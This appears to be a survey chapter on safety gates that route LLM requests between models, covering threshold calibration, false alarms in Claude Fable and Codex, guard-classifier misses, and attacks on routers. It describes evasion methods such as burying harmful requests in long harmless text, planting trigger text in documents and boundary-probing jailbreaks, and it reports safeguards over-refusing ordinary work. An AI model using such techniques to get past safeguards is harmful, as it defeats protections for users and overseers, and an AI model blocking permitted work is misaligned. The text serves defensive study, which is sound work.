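1. The primary scores every answer on the list.
2. The system keeps the answers whose scores are within λ of the highest.
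3. If only one answer is left, the system returns it.
4. If several are left, the guardian scores them and the system returns the guardian's favourite.

Suppose the primary assigns four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, so the gap between the top two is 0.50. If λ is 0.40, the first answer stands, but if λ is 0.60, the guardian chooses between the first two. A higher λ therefore makes the system more cautious.

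To choose λ, the developer measures how much is lost on each calibration example by letting the primary shorten the list. The loss is the guardian's score for the best answer on the full list, minus its score for the best answer on the shortened one. If the guardian's favourite is still on the list, the loss is 0. A higher λ keeps more answers, so the loss can only fall as λ rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

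n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ r

Here n is the number of calibration examples, R(λ) is their average loss and r is the risk budget. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives a simpler form:

total loss + 1 ≤ r × (n + 1)

The added 1 counts the next request as if it had the worst possible loss. This keeps the expected loss on a new request to at most r if the request comes from the same source as the calibration examples.

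With 400 examples and a budget of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 401, or 20.05, so the total loss can be at most 19.05. If each loss is 0 or 1, the developer can accept up to 19 losses of 1, one fewer than the 20 that make up 5% of 400.

Small budgets require many more examples. The right-hand side must reach 1 even if there are no losses, so for a budget of 0.1%, n + 1 must be at least 1,000, which means at least 999 examples. With 400 examples, no budget below about 0.25% is possible.

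Overman and Bayati also prove that no other rule based on a single score-gap threshold can do much better for the primary's objective within the same budget, and that the possible improvement shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof doesn't cover gates that use other information, such as a classifier trained to recognise harm.

### Results for accuracy and safety

The first experiment used 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, and the guardian was the full GPT-4.1. A loss occurred when the guardian would have chosen the right answer but the primary had removed it from the list. In each of 30 trials, the team calibrated λ on 400 random questions and tested it on the other 284.

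| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| Budget of 25% | 62.1% | $0.19 | 27.7% |
| Budget of 10% | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62.1% |
| Budget of 5% | 80.6% | $0.52 | 78.9% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

With a 5% budget, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and the cost fell by 16%. Accuracy can fall by less than the budget because the primary is sometimes right where the guardian is wrong, which raises accuracy but does not reduce the loss.

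Conformal Arbitrage had no consistent advantage over random routing at the same average cost. It was 3.1 points more accurate at the 10% budget and 1.1 points less accurate at the 25% budget. Part of the problem was that the guardian chose from the shortened list of answers. When it could choose from all four, accuracy at the 25% budget rose from 62.1% to 68.7% and the cost rose by about a tenth.

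Overman and Bayati's second experiment, on safety, used PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with two replies each. People had labelled which reply was more helpful, which was safer, and how severe any harm in each was, from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1, as the primary, scored the replies for helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. The guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower human severity label. Each of the 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing.

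| System | More helpful reply chosen | Average excess severity | Prompts sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| Budget of 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19.0% |
| Budget of 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| Budget of 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

The average excess severity stayed within every budget. But the gate had to send nearly all prompts to the guardian to meet the strictest budget, because the score gap was a poor signal of danger. The gap measured how much higher the primary scored one reply than the other for helpfulness, and a model that ignores safety can score a dangerous reply much higher than a safe one. Even on helpfulness, the primary agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance. The gate never beat random routing by more than 3.7 points.

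The guardian's 15.6% is also odd. The team had excluded prompts where the safer reply was also the more helpful one, so a rule that always picked the safer reply should have scored 0%. Apparently, the severity labels disagreed with the labels marking which reply was safer on about one prompt in six.

A smaller problem is that the formula adds 1 to the total, which is correct only if no single loss can exceed 1. Excess severity can be as high as 3, so a guarantee for that measure requires adding 3. The difference is slight with 500 examples and these budgets, but a budget of 0.001 would need at least 2,999 examples instead of 999.

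### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers an average, so a gate can meet its budget and still fail badly on one subject. If a tenth of requests concern chemistry and the gate gets half of them wrong, it meets a 5% budget as long as it makes no mistakes elsewhere. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In the safety experiment, the severity at a budget of 0.40 averaged 0.379 across 30 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.064, so some trials probably exceeded the budget.

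The guarantee also requires future requests to resemble the calibration set, and attackers have an incentive to send requests that don't. Even without attackers, a threshold calibrated on one product's users has no guarantee for another product's users.

Both experiments had short lists of possible answers. A language model writing free text has no such list, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that free text would need specially designed loss measures.

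The guarantee also depends on how good the guardian is, because it only limits how much worse the system does than the guardian would have done, as measured by the guardian's own scores. In the safety experiment, the guardian could read human labels for the replies it was choosing between. Replies to new requests from real users have no such labels, so a deployed system would need a model or a person as the guardian, and either would make mistakes that the budget doesn't account for.

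A developer can use the same calculation for a gate that scores harm directly. The loss is then 1 for each harmful request that the gate misses, and the developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies the inequality. The choice of calibration set matters a great deal because a random sample of 400 requests from traffic where one in 10,000 is harmful will usually contain no harmful requests. On such a sample, a gate that never fired would have no losses and would easily meet a 5% budget.

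The calibration set should therefore consist of harmful requests, so that the budget limits the share of harmful requests the gate misses. Limiting misses to 0.1% requires at least 999 harmful examples, and the gate must catch all of them. A separate set of harmless requests can show how many false alarms the threshold causes.

### How Anthropic moved Fable's boundary

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. They fired on almost every biology request. Anthropic later explained that it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is the reasoning behind Chow's rule, with a very high penalty for a miss, though Anthropic has not published a figure for it.

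*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company calls this extra caution a safety margin. A wide margin reduces misses, and it also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary will usually reach harmless material.

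The margin can also grow. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

False alarms also affected people who were not doing dangerous biological research. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable on launch day to plan a port of salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, to another programming language. Fable's safeguards immediately rejected the request, presumably because of its genomics vocabulary, and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already ported several other programs with Opus models, so Fable had no advantage for this task. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that the safeguards also stopped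 some users' sessions mid-task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The work took several weeks:

- The team rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed content from content the safeguards should catch, and described harmless uses in detail.
- Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
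- The team produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
- It then checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, as do some low-risk questions that fall within the remaining margin.

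Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have let through more harmful requests. Retraining can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other if the new classifier is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says its new classifier is, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change, so we can't tell from the 85% figure alone how much of the improvement came from better separation and how much from a higher threshold.

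Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the reduction in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same figure could fit both descriptions only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such requests or if the other fallbacks had fallen at the same rate. Neither description gives a false alarm rate, which can't be calculated without the number of harmless requests users sent. Anthropic says only that, as of September, biology is among the categories with its lowest false alarm rates.

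A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing what counts as harmful. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow users to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop attacks that use them. Partly for this reason, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some requests that the classifier flagged correctly under the old policy would now be false alarms, so error rates from before and after such a change are not comparable.

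Anthropic is setting a separate boundary for professional biologists and leaving the general one unchanged. Its access programme gives vetted researchers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards for their field. When Anthropic announced the model, it had enrolled the first participants and planned to open the programme to more scientists. Chow's rule supports this approach, because a vetted researcher's request is less likely to be harmful and a false alarm does that researcher more harm.

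## How gates go wrong in ordinary use

When no attacker is involved, most documented gate mistakes are false alarms, because users notice when they are switched away from the model they chose. Users don't complain about misses, so the evidence for them comes mainly from laboratory tests.

### Legitimate work that resembles misuse

Security engineers and biologists use much the same vocabulary as the people a gate should stop. Codex users began to complain within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. The post is evidence of an unannounced switch, but not necessarily of a false alarm, because it doesn't describe the subscriber's work. According to a message quoted in the forum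 thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, every version of Codex would notify users when their requests went to another model.

Vaughan lists later complaints, including one from a developer who was only reorganising the interface of an authorised project. Another post on the same blog, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantial reports between April and July 2026. In one, a user said that false alarms had also blocked the identity check that was supposed to prevent them. These are users' own accounts, and neither the users nor the blog had access to the classifier's scores. The reports show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was or which words caused it.

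The blog also describes a mistake by a related component, an automatic reviewer that checks the coding agent's actions. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the reviewer's written instructions, and it began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), on 5 August OpenAI also changed how its cyber-capable models work with the approval system. The reviewer doesn't choose between models, but any gate that follows written instructions can fail the same way. Developers can catch such errors by running a fixed set of harmless requests through the gate before every update.

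OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean they broke its rules. Clicking the thumbs-down button helps improve the system but does not immediately lift checks on an account. Users who are repeatedly blocked can send the support team the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. A company that uses the API should also give each customer a separate identifier, because otherwise OpenAI can cut off the whole company's access over one customer's suspicious activity.

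Claude Fable 5 drew similar complaints in June 2026. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Silicon Canals found that Fable fell back when asked to explain what a prion (a type of infectious protein) is. Noqta reported that Fable rejected requests to edit résumés containing job titles such as "Application Security Architect".

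The prion and résumé cases probably have different causes. In the prion case, the gate applied Anthropic's launch policy on biology, which the company narrowed in August. In the résumé case, the classifier probably reacted to the vocabulary, since editing a job title is not a cybersecurity task. The remedy for that is to train it on more harmless text that contains the same words.

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced in July drew further complaints. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that the classifier particularly affected programmers working in C, C++ and Rust, and that ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a fallback. In one case, a request to find unused lines of code caused a switch from Fable to Opus.

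An average per session also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable fell back on about 8% of tasks in one set of tests and refused about 35% of the long tasks in another, Agents' Last Exam. A gate has more chances to make a mistake on a long task. If it wrongly fires on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 33% of harmless 40-step tasks. Developers should measure false alarms per task as well as per request.

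The Decoder reported in autumn 2025 that, according to one user's technical review, ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's own personality or awareness. Users complained about the switches, which happened without notice, and some found them patronising. The article gives no false alarm rate.

Whether those switches were errors depends on what the router was meant to cover. If it was only for acute distress, as OpenAI first described it, a switch on a harmless personal message is a false alarm. But many such messages fall under the sensitive and emotional topics that Turley named, and switching on those would be correct. A developer has to define the gate's scope before anyone can count its errors.

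### Misses outside the training data

A gate may miss harmful requests that are longer than its training examples or differ from them in language or subject. Most published tests are of guard classifiers, but a request-level gate can use the same kind of model.

Guard classifiers can miss far more harmful content when the input is long. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded labelled examples from 17 safety test sets with harmless Wikipedia passages. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words and the example's position from beginning to end. They tested 13 guard classifiers, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the share of harmful examples caught fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The table shows the percentage caught by four of the classifiers.

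| Guard classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

To separate the effect of length from that of the harmless text, the team also filled the space with copies of the harmful example. Average accuracy on harmful examples then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the harmful part became a smaller share of the text. Accuracy on harmless examples hardly changed on average, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

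One remedy is to split long text into sections and check each one. With settings chosen to suit the text's length, this improved the average score of six classifiers by 22% over five test sets. But each extra check can produce a false alarm, and a harmful request spread over several sections may look harmless in each. The main test used encyclopedia text, so the losses in real conversations may be different.

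Language affects some classifiers more than others. PolyGuardPrompts, a test described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so differences in subject can't explain differences between languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores for classifying the chatbot's replies. WildGuard's score fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 66.4 to 46.8. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic, so a multilingual classifier can avoid most of this drop.

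Good results on one multilingual test may not carry over to another. *SingGuard* (2026) compares classifiers on the users' messages in PolyGuardPrompts and on RTP-LX, a collection of real toxic prompts in several languages. At its loose setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 75% of the harmful messages in PolyGuardPrompts but only 35% in RTP-LX. Nearly all its flags were correct on both tests, so the weaker result on RTP-LX came from missed messages. Some of these misses may be due to different definitions of harm, because a classifier built to detect dangerous requests may not flag an insult.

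Familiar test questions can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from published datasets with accuracy on new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's fell by only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that some classifiers had adapted too closely to public tests or had seen the prompts during training.

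In the log, a harmful request that the gate missed looks like any other request with a low score. To find these misses, developers have to ask people to label a sample of the traffic that did not trigger the gate, with extra examples from rare languages and long conversations. They can also translate known harmful requests and check whether the scores fall.

Developers can retrain the gate on the misses they find, but they need new examples to test the result. The HaloGuard team created extra training data based on their classifier's failures on PolyGuardPrompts. On that test, the new version missed 360 harmful replies (about 7%) and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones (about 6%). Because the test had influenced the training, these figures don't show how well the classifier would do on unfamiliar conversations.

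When a gate misses a request in another language, the base model's own safety training may be as strong in that language as in English, or stronger. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models and found 22 that were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. A developer therefore has to test the gate and the base model separately in each language.

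### Content the user did not type

A gate that reads files, search results and memories can fire when the user's own message is harmless. Noqta reported that a researcher, Mike Famulare, triggered Fable's fallback just by typing "Hello". The cause could have been details of earlier biology work in Claude's memory, or the classifier may have misjudged the greeting itself. A developer could check by scoring the message again without the memory.

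Coding agents are especially prone to this problem because they read many files without being asked to. it-daily found that trigger words in project files could cause a fallback even when the user had not typed them. These cases appear in the log as a high score for the whole input but a low one for the user's message alone.

If the gate scored each file and search result separately, the developer could identify which one caused a false alarm and tell the user which file to remove. Ignoring attached content would prevent these false alarms, but then anyone could get a harmful request past the gate by putting it in a file.

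### Flags that keep coming back

A language model usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply, and so do many gates. One flagged message can therefore trigger the gate again on every later turn, even after the subject has changed. Anthropic warns Fable users about this and suggests editing the earlier message.

A developer can check whether an old message is setting off the gate by scoring the newest message with and without the history. If the gate fires only when the history is included, it is probably reacting to the old message. Letting the user edit that message solves the problem for them. The developer should also avoid counting the old message as a new offence each turn. Otherwise, one false alarm followed by nine harmless turns could put ten flags on the account.

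Account-level checks can continue in a new conversation. When OpenAI introduced its additional checks for GPT-5.6, it planned for activity in Codex to affect requests in ChatGPT and vice versa. The checks were temporary, but new activity that looked risky could extend them. Users see delays on unrelated requests, and editing the latest message won't help. Support staff need to be able to see which requests triggered the checks and clear any that were false alarms.

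### Switches partway through an answer

When a gate fires partway through an answer, the second model has to continue an answer it did not start. It may use different names for the same parts of a program, or repeat a step the base model already completed.

A switch between models can be easy to overlook. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable sometimes switched to Opus in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. OpenAI's API can instead cut off an answer with an error, and an application that ignores the error may present the fragment as a complete answer.

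For a short answer, the simplest remedy is to discard the partial answer and let the second model start again. In a long agent task, the first model may already have changed files or sent messages, so the second model needs a record of those actions. Restarting also costs more because the second model has to process the whole conversation. Anthropic gives users a credit for part of this cost.

### A second model that is weaker or also blocked

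Sometimes the second model handles the flagged request well. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure, and 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards had blocked. Opus therefore answered about 38 of every 100 questions correctly, which prevented most of the harm from the false alarms.

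On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus, the weaker fallback model, was 17.6%. Some of the difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder. With 35% of tasks diverted, these rates imply an overall pass rate of about 21.0%, but DeepLearning.AI reports 22.0%.

A developer can measure how much false alarms worsen answers by collecting harmless requests that the gate wrongly flagged and giving each one to both models. If the capable model does much better than the safety-tuned one, the developer can either improve the safety-tuned model or make the gate more precise.

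The fallback model may also refuse. Vaughan warns that GPT-5.2 is stricter than the newer Codex models about security-related requests, so an engineer doing defensive work could lose the better model and then get no answer from the weaker one. In Claude, a cybersecurity request that Opus 5.5 passes to Opus 4.8 can be blocked again there. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, but that programme does not currently include Opus 5.5. The log should record both the first gate's decision and the fallback model's, so that the developer doesn't mistake the fallback model's refusal for a failure of the first gate.

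If a developer has not set up a fallback in the Claude API, a flagged request still returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason. Software that checks only the status code will treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

### Telling three faults apart

Suppose a user reports that a system gave dangerous instructions. The gate may have missed the request, the safety-tuned model may have answered it badly, or the gate may have fired after the base model had written the dangerous part. To distinguish these faults, the developer needs a log showing the gate's scores, when it fired and which model wrote each part of the answer.

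| Fault | Evidence in the log | How to confirm it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate misjudged the request | It stayed quiet on a harmful request or fired on a harmless one | Have people label the request without seeing its score | The threshold, the training examples or the policy |
| The second model answered badly | The gate fired correctly before any output, and the second model wrote the bad answer | Send the request directly to the second model several times | The second model or its instructions |
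| The gate fired too late | The base model wrote harmful text before the switch | Find where the text first became harmful and compare that with the moment of firing | Check earlier, or hold text back until the check is complete |

The same checks work for a complaint from a distressed ChatGPT user who received a cold reply. If the usual model wrote the reply, the router probably failed to detect the distress. If the specialist model wrote it, the router routed the message correctly and the specialist needs improvement.

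Two faults can also occur together. For example, the gate may raise a false alarm on a toxicologist's harmless question and send it to a weaker model, which then answers it incorrectly.

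## How attackers target the gate

Attackers deliberately search for gate mistakes that honest users find only by accident. An attacker rewords a request after each failure and reuses whatever works. A gate that catches nearly all ordinary harmful requests can therefore still fail against a patient attacker.

### Four goals

An attacker's most dangerous goal is to keep a harmful request with the capable model. This requires only an ordinary account, but the capable model may still refuse a request that gets past the gate. The gate is often the harder obstacle. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute got past the models' own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found. The institute considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the separate classifiers.

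Other attackers care about money or answer quality. A customer who wants an expensive model's answers at a cheap model's price only needs to control their own requests. Someone who wants to run up a company's costs can send requests through its public chatbot. Making other people's answers worse is harder, because the attacker has to insert text into those people's requests.

An attacker may also want the gate to raise false alarms for other people. If the gate reads files and search results, as Fable's does, an attacker could trigger it by planting text in a document that the victim's assistant will read. If the developer counts flags against each account, the planted text could get an honest user restricted. The developer can limit the damage by checking where a flagged document came from before counting the flag.

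Attackers also try to learn where the boundary lies, usually so that they can later keep a harmful request just inside it.

| Goal | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Keep a harmful request with the capable model | An ordinary account |
| Get a costlier model, or run up someone's bill | An account, or a chatbot that the victim pays for |
| Give other users a weaker model or false alarms | A way to put text into what their system reads |
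| Learn the boundary | Many requests, and some sign of each decision |

Every goal is easier for an attacker who knows about the gate. An attacker with the gate's weights can calculate which changes to the text lower the score, or can remove the gate if it is inside a downloaded model. An attacker who sees only the scores can still tell whether one attempt came closer to succeeding than another. Developers should therefore keep the weights and scores private and reveal at most the final decision.

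Just knowing which model the gate chose helps an attacker, as Anthropic acknowledged when it made Fable's hidden safeguard visible. Attackers can sometimes detect the choice even when it is hidden, because the two models usually differ in speed and style.

UK AISI developed an automated attack that learned only whether the classifier had flagged each request. It needed about 660,000 queries to find jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In both cases, the jailbreaks also worked on questions outside the set used to develop them.

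### Steering cost routers

Researchers have studied attacks on model switching mostly in cost routers, which send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested four open-source routers. They used an automated search to find short strings of text that raised a router's estimate of difficulty, and they could add the same string to any question.

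When attackers had full access to the router, their strings redirected 73% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the cheap model, depending on the router and the test. Strings made for one router often worked on another, redirecting 16% to 82% of these questions on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The added text rarely made the answers worse, so a customer who used it would usually get the full benefit of the expensive model.

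Results on commercial routers in late 2024 varied widely. On Unify, the strings redirected 79% to 91% of the questions that had gone to the cheap model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, they redirected only 15% to 21%. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every question to a more expensive model, while others had no effect.

Simply telling the open-source routers to treat a question as complex did not work well. But *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that a short phrase about how to respond could steer GPT-5's router to a less secure model. OpenAI designed that router to consider explicit requests to think hard. Attackers can directly influence a gate that acts on users' stated preferences.

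Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers against three attacks. One used the router's weights, one used only its scores, and one used no information from the router under attack. An attack succeeded if the text it added redirected a request that would otherwise have gone to the other model. They report an average success rate above 80%, but that figure holds only for attacks that push questions toward the expensive model. The table averages their results over nine combinations of router and attack.

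| Attacker's aim | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Send school maths questions to the expensive model | 80% | 41% and 99% |
| Send school maths questions to the cheap model | 47% | 9% and 95% |
| Send harmful requests to the cheap model | 33% | 6% and 92% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text tends to make a request look more complex, which would explain why lowering the score is harder than raising it. The worst result for safety came from a router that the attack could steer 92% of the time, where the share of jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

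### What carries over to safety gates

Cost routers and request-level safety gates are both small learned classifiers that compare a score with a threshold, and both read text that users control. The router studies show that text which hardly affects a large language model can still mislead a small classifier in front of it. They also show that keeping a gate's design secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can practise on a similar one.

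These success rates do not carry over to safety gates. Both teams set the thresholds to send roughly half the questions to each model, which leaves many questions near the boundary. A safety gate sends a much smaller share of traffic to the safety-tuned model, and a plainly harmful request may score far above the threshold, so the attacker would have to lower its score further. Developers also train safety gates on known attacks, whereas these routers learned from ordinary questions.

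The direction of the attack also differs, because an attacker who wants to keep a harmful request with the capable model has to lower a danger score, not raise a difficulty score. Adding text may work better here than it did for making hard questions look easy. In tests with long documents, Chen, Wu and Hu found that harmless material can hide a harmful passage from many guard classifiers.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker wanted to reach the cheap model because it gave harmful answers to 76% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with only 10.4% for the expensive one. With Fable's gate, an attacker gains nothing by tricking it into switching to Opus, because Claude users can select Opus directly. But a fallback model would give attackers a new route to harmful answers if it were less careful than the base model and users could reach it only through the gate.

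### A detector and attackers who adapt

Zhang and colleagues also built RerouteGuard, a detector that screens requests before they reach the router. It pairs each new request with each of four ordinary questions and estimates whether the two are of the same kind. It blocks the request if at least three of the four comparisons indicate an attack. The check takes 0.009 seconds.

On four test sets, RerouteGuard almost always identified correctly which requests contained the added strings. It wrongly blocked about 4% of a separate set of genuinely difficult questions. The test strings were new but came from the same three attack methods as the training examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on fixed collections of known attacks, which is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who responds to it.

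Zhang and colleagues adapted two of their attacks to avoid the detector, RerouteGuard. The version that used only scores never succeeded. The version that used RerouteGuard's weights succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. RerouteGuard would therefore still stop most such attacks if its weights leaked, but not nearly all.

The experiment did not include an adapted version of the third attack, in which a language model writes natural-sounding text, because that attack uses no feedback. A person could still revise the text after each failure, and the experiment does not show how often this would work.

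Shafran and colleagues give a clearer example of a defence that failed once the attacker adapted. A filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered questions sent to one router, with 3% false alarms. The team then searched for strings that read more naturally, and in their example the same filter caught none. The new strings redirected 70% of school maths questions on that router, down from 98%, so a defence that attackers can evade may still weaken their attacks.

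Shafran and colleagues considered having a large language model inspect or rephrase every request but rejected this as too expensive for a system meant to save money. A safety gate has a different purpose, so its developer might accept the expense. Rephrasing could still worsen answers to honest users.

### The limit on weak filters

A gate usually does far less computation than the base model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this limit can make some harmful prompts impossible for the gate to recognise. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts, runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they construct a model and a second source, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No such filter can tell the two sources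 apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In one kind, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two primes.

Suppose n is 33, the starting number is 2 and the puzzle requires a million squarings. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can reduce the exponent, 2^1,000,000, to its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. That remainder is 16, so the answer is the remainder of 2^16 after division by 33, which is 31 and takes only four squarings to compute. When n is too large to factor, anyone who doesn't already know its factors has to do the million squarings one after another.

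In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker locks a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle and hides the result in text that resembles an ordinary prompt. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, but the model has enough to solve it and follow the instruction.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. This is an established assumption in cryptography, but nobody has proved it.
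- The filter runs much faster than the model, which is true of most gates.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues designed it to do so, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived.

The theorem therefore rules out a general method for building weak filters that work on every possible model. It does not show that the gate in a particular product must fail, or how often it would. Ordinary models can create a milder version of the problem, because a base model may be able to process coded text or a rare language that the gate cannot.

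One possible defence is a filter with as much computing power as the model, which could also solve the puzzle, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model. Two-stage screening would not help, because the hidden prompts do not look suspicious enough to be sent to the powerful filter.

A check on the answer could also work when the harm is easy to recognise. But another of the paper's theorems shows that when the answer's harm is itself hidden behind a puzzle, even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail.

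The theorems do not cover filters with access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe, but they do not prove that internal access would be enough.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published a related proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt from an adaptive attacker. The agency presents the result as a reason to keep monitoring and updating AI systems after release.

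### Checking answers together with requests

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. Attackers could also have the model answer in disguised language that looked harmless to the output classifier, which did not have access to the prompt.

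Such disguises make the capable model perform worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. A developer whose fallback model is deliberately weaker could compare the capable model's performance under attack with the fallback model's normal performance. If the capable model does no better, the attacker has gained little by evading the gate.

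Cunningham and colleagues' solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it and takes the prompt into account. They reduced the computation it requires, first by screening in two stages and then by using a probe on the base model's activations as the first stage.

Testers tried to find a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the number of serious breaks, which are methods that got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Costs are scaled so that the first row is 100.

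| System | Cost | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier alone needs. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker, because the counts of serious breaks are so small. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage version, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, and testers would find one or none about half the time. If it were as easy to break as the original design, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. These estimates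 assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not.

The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

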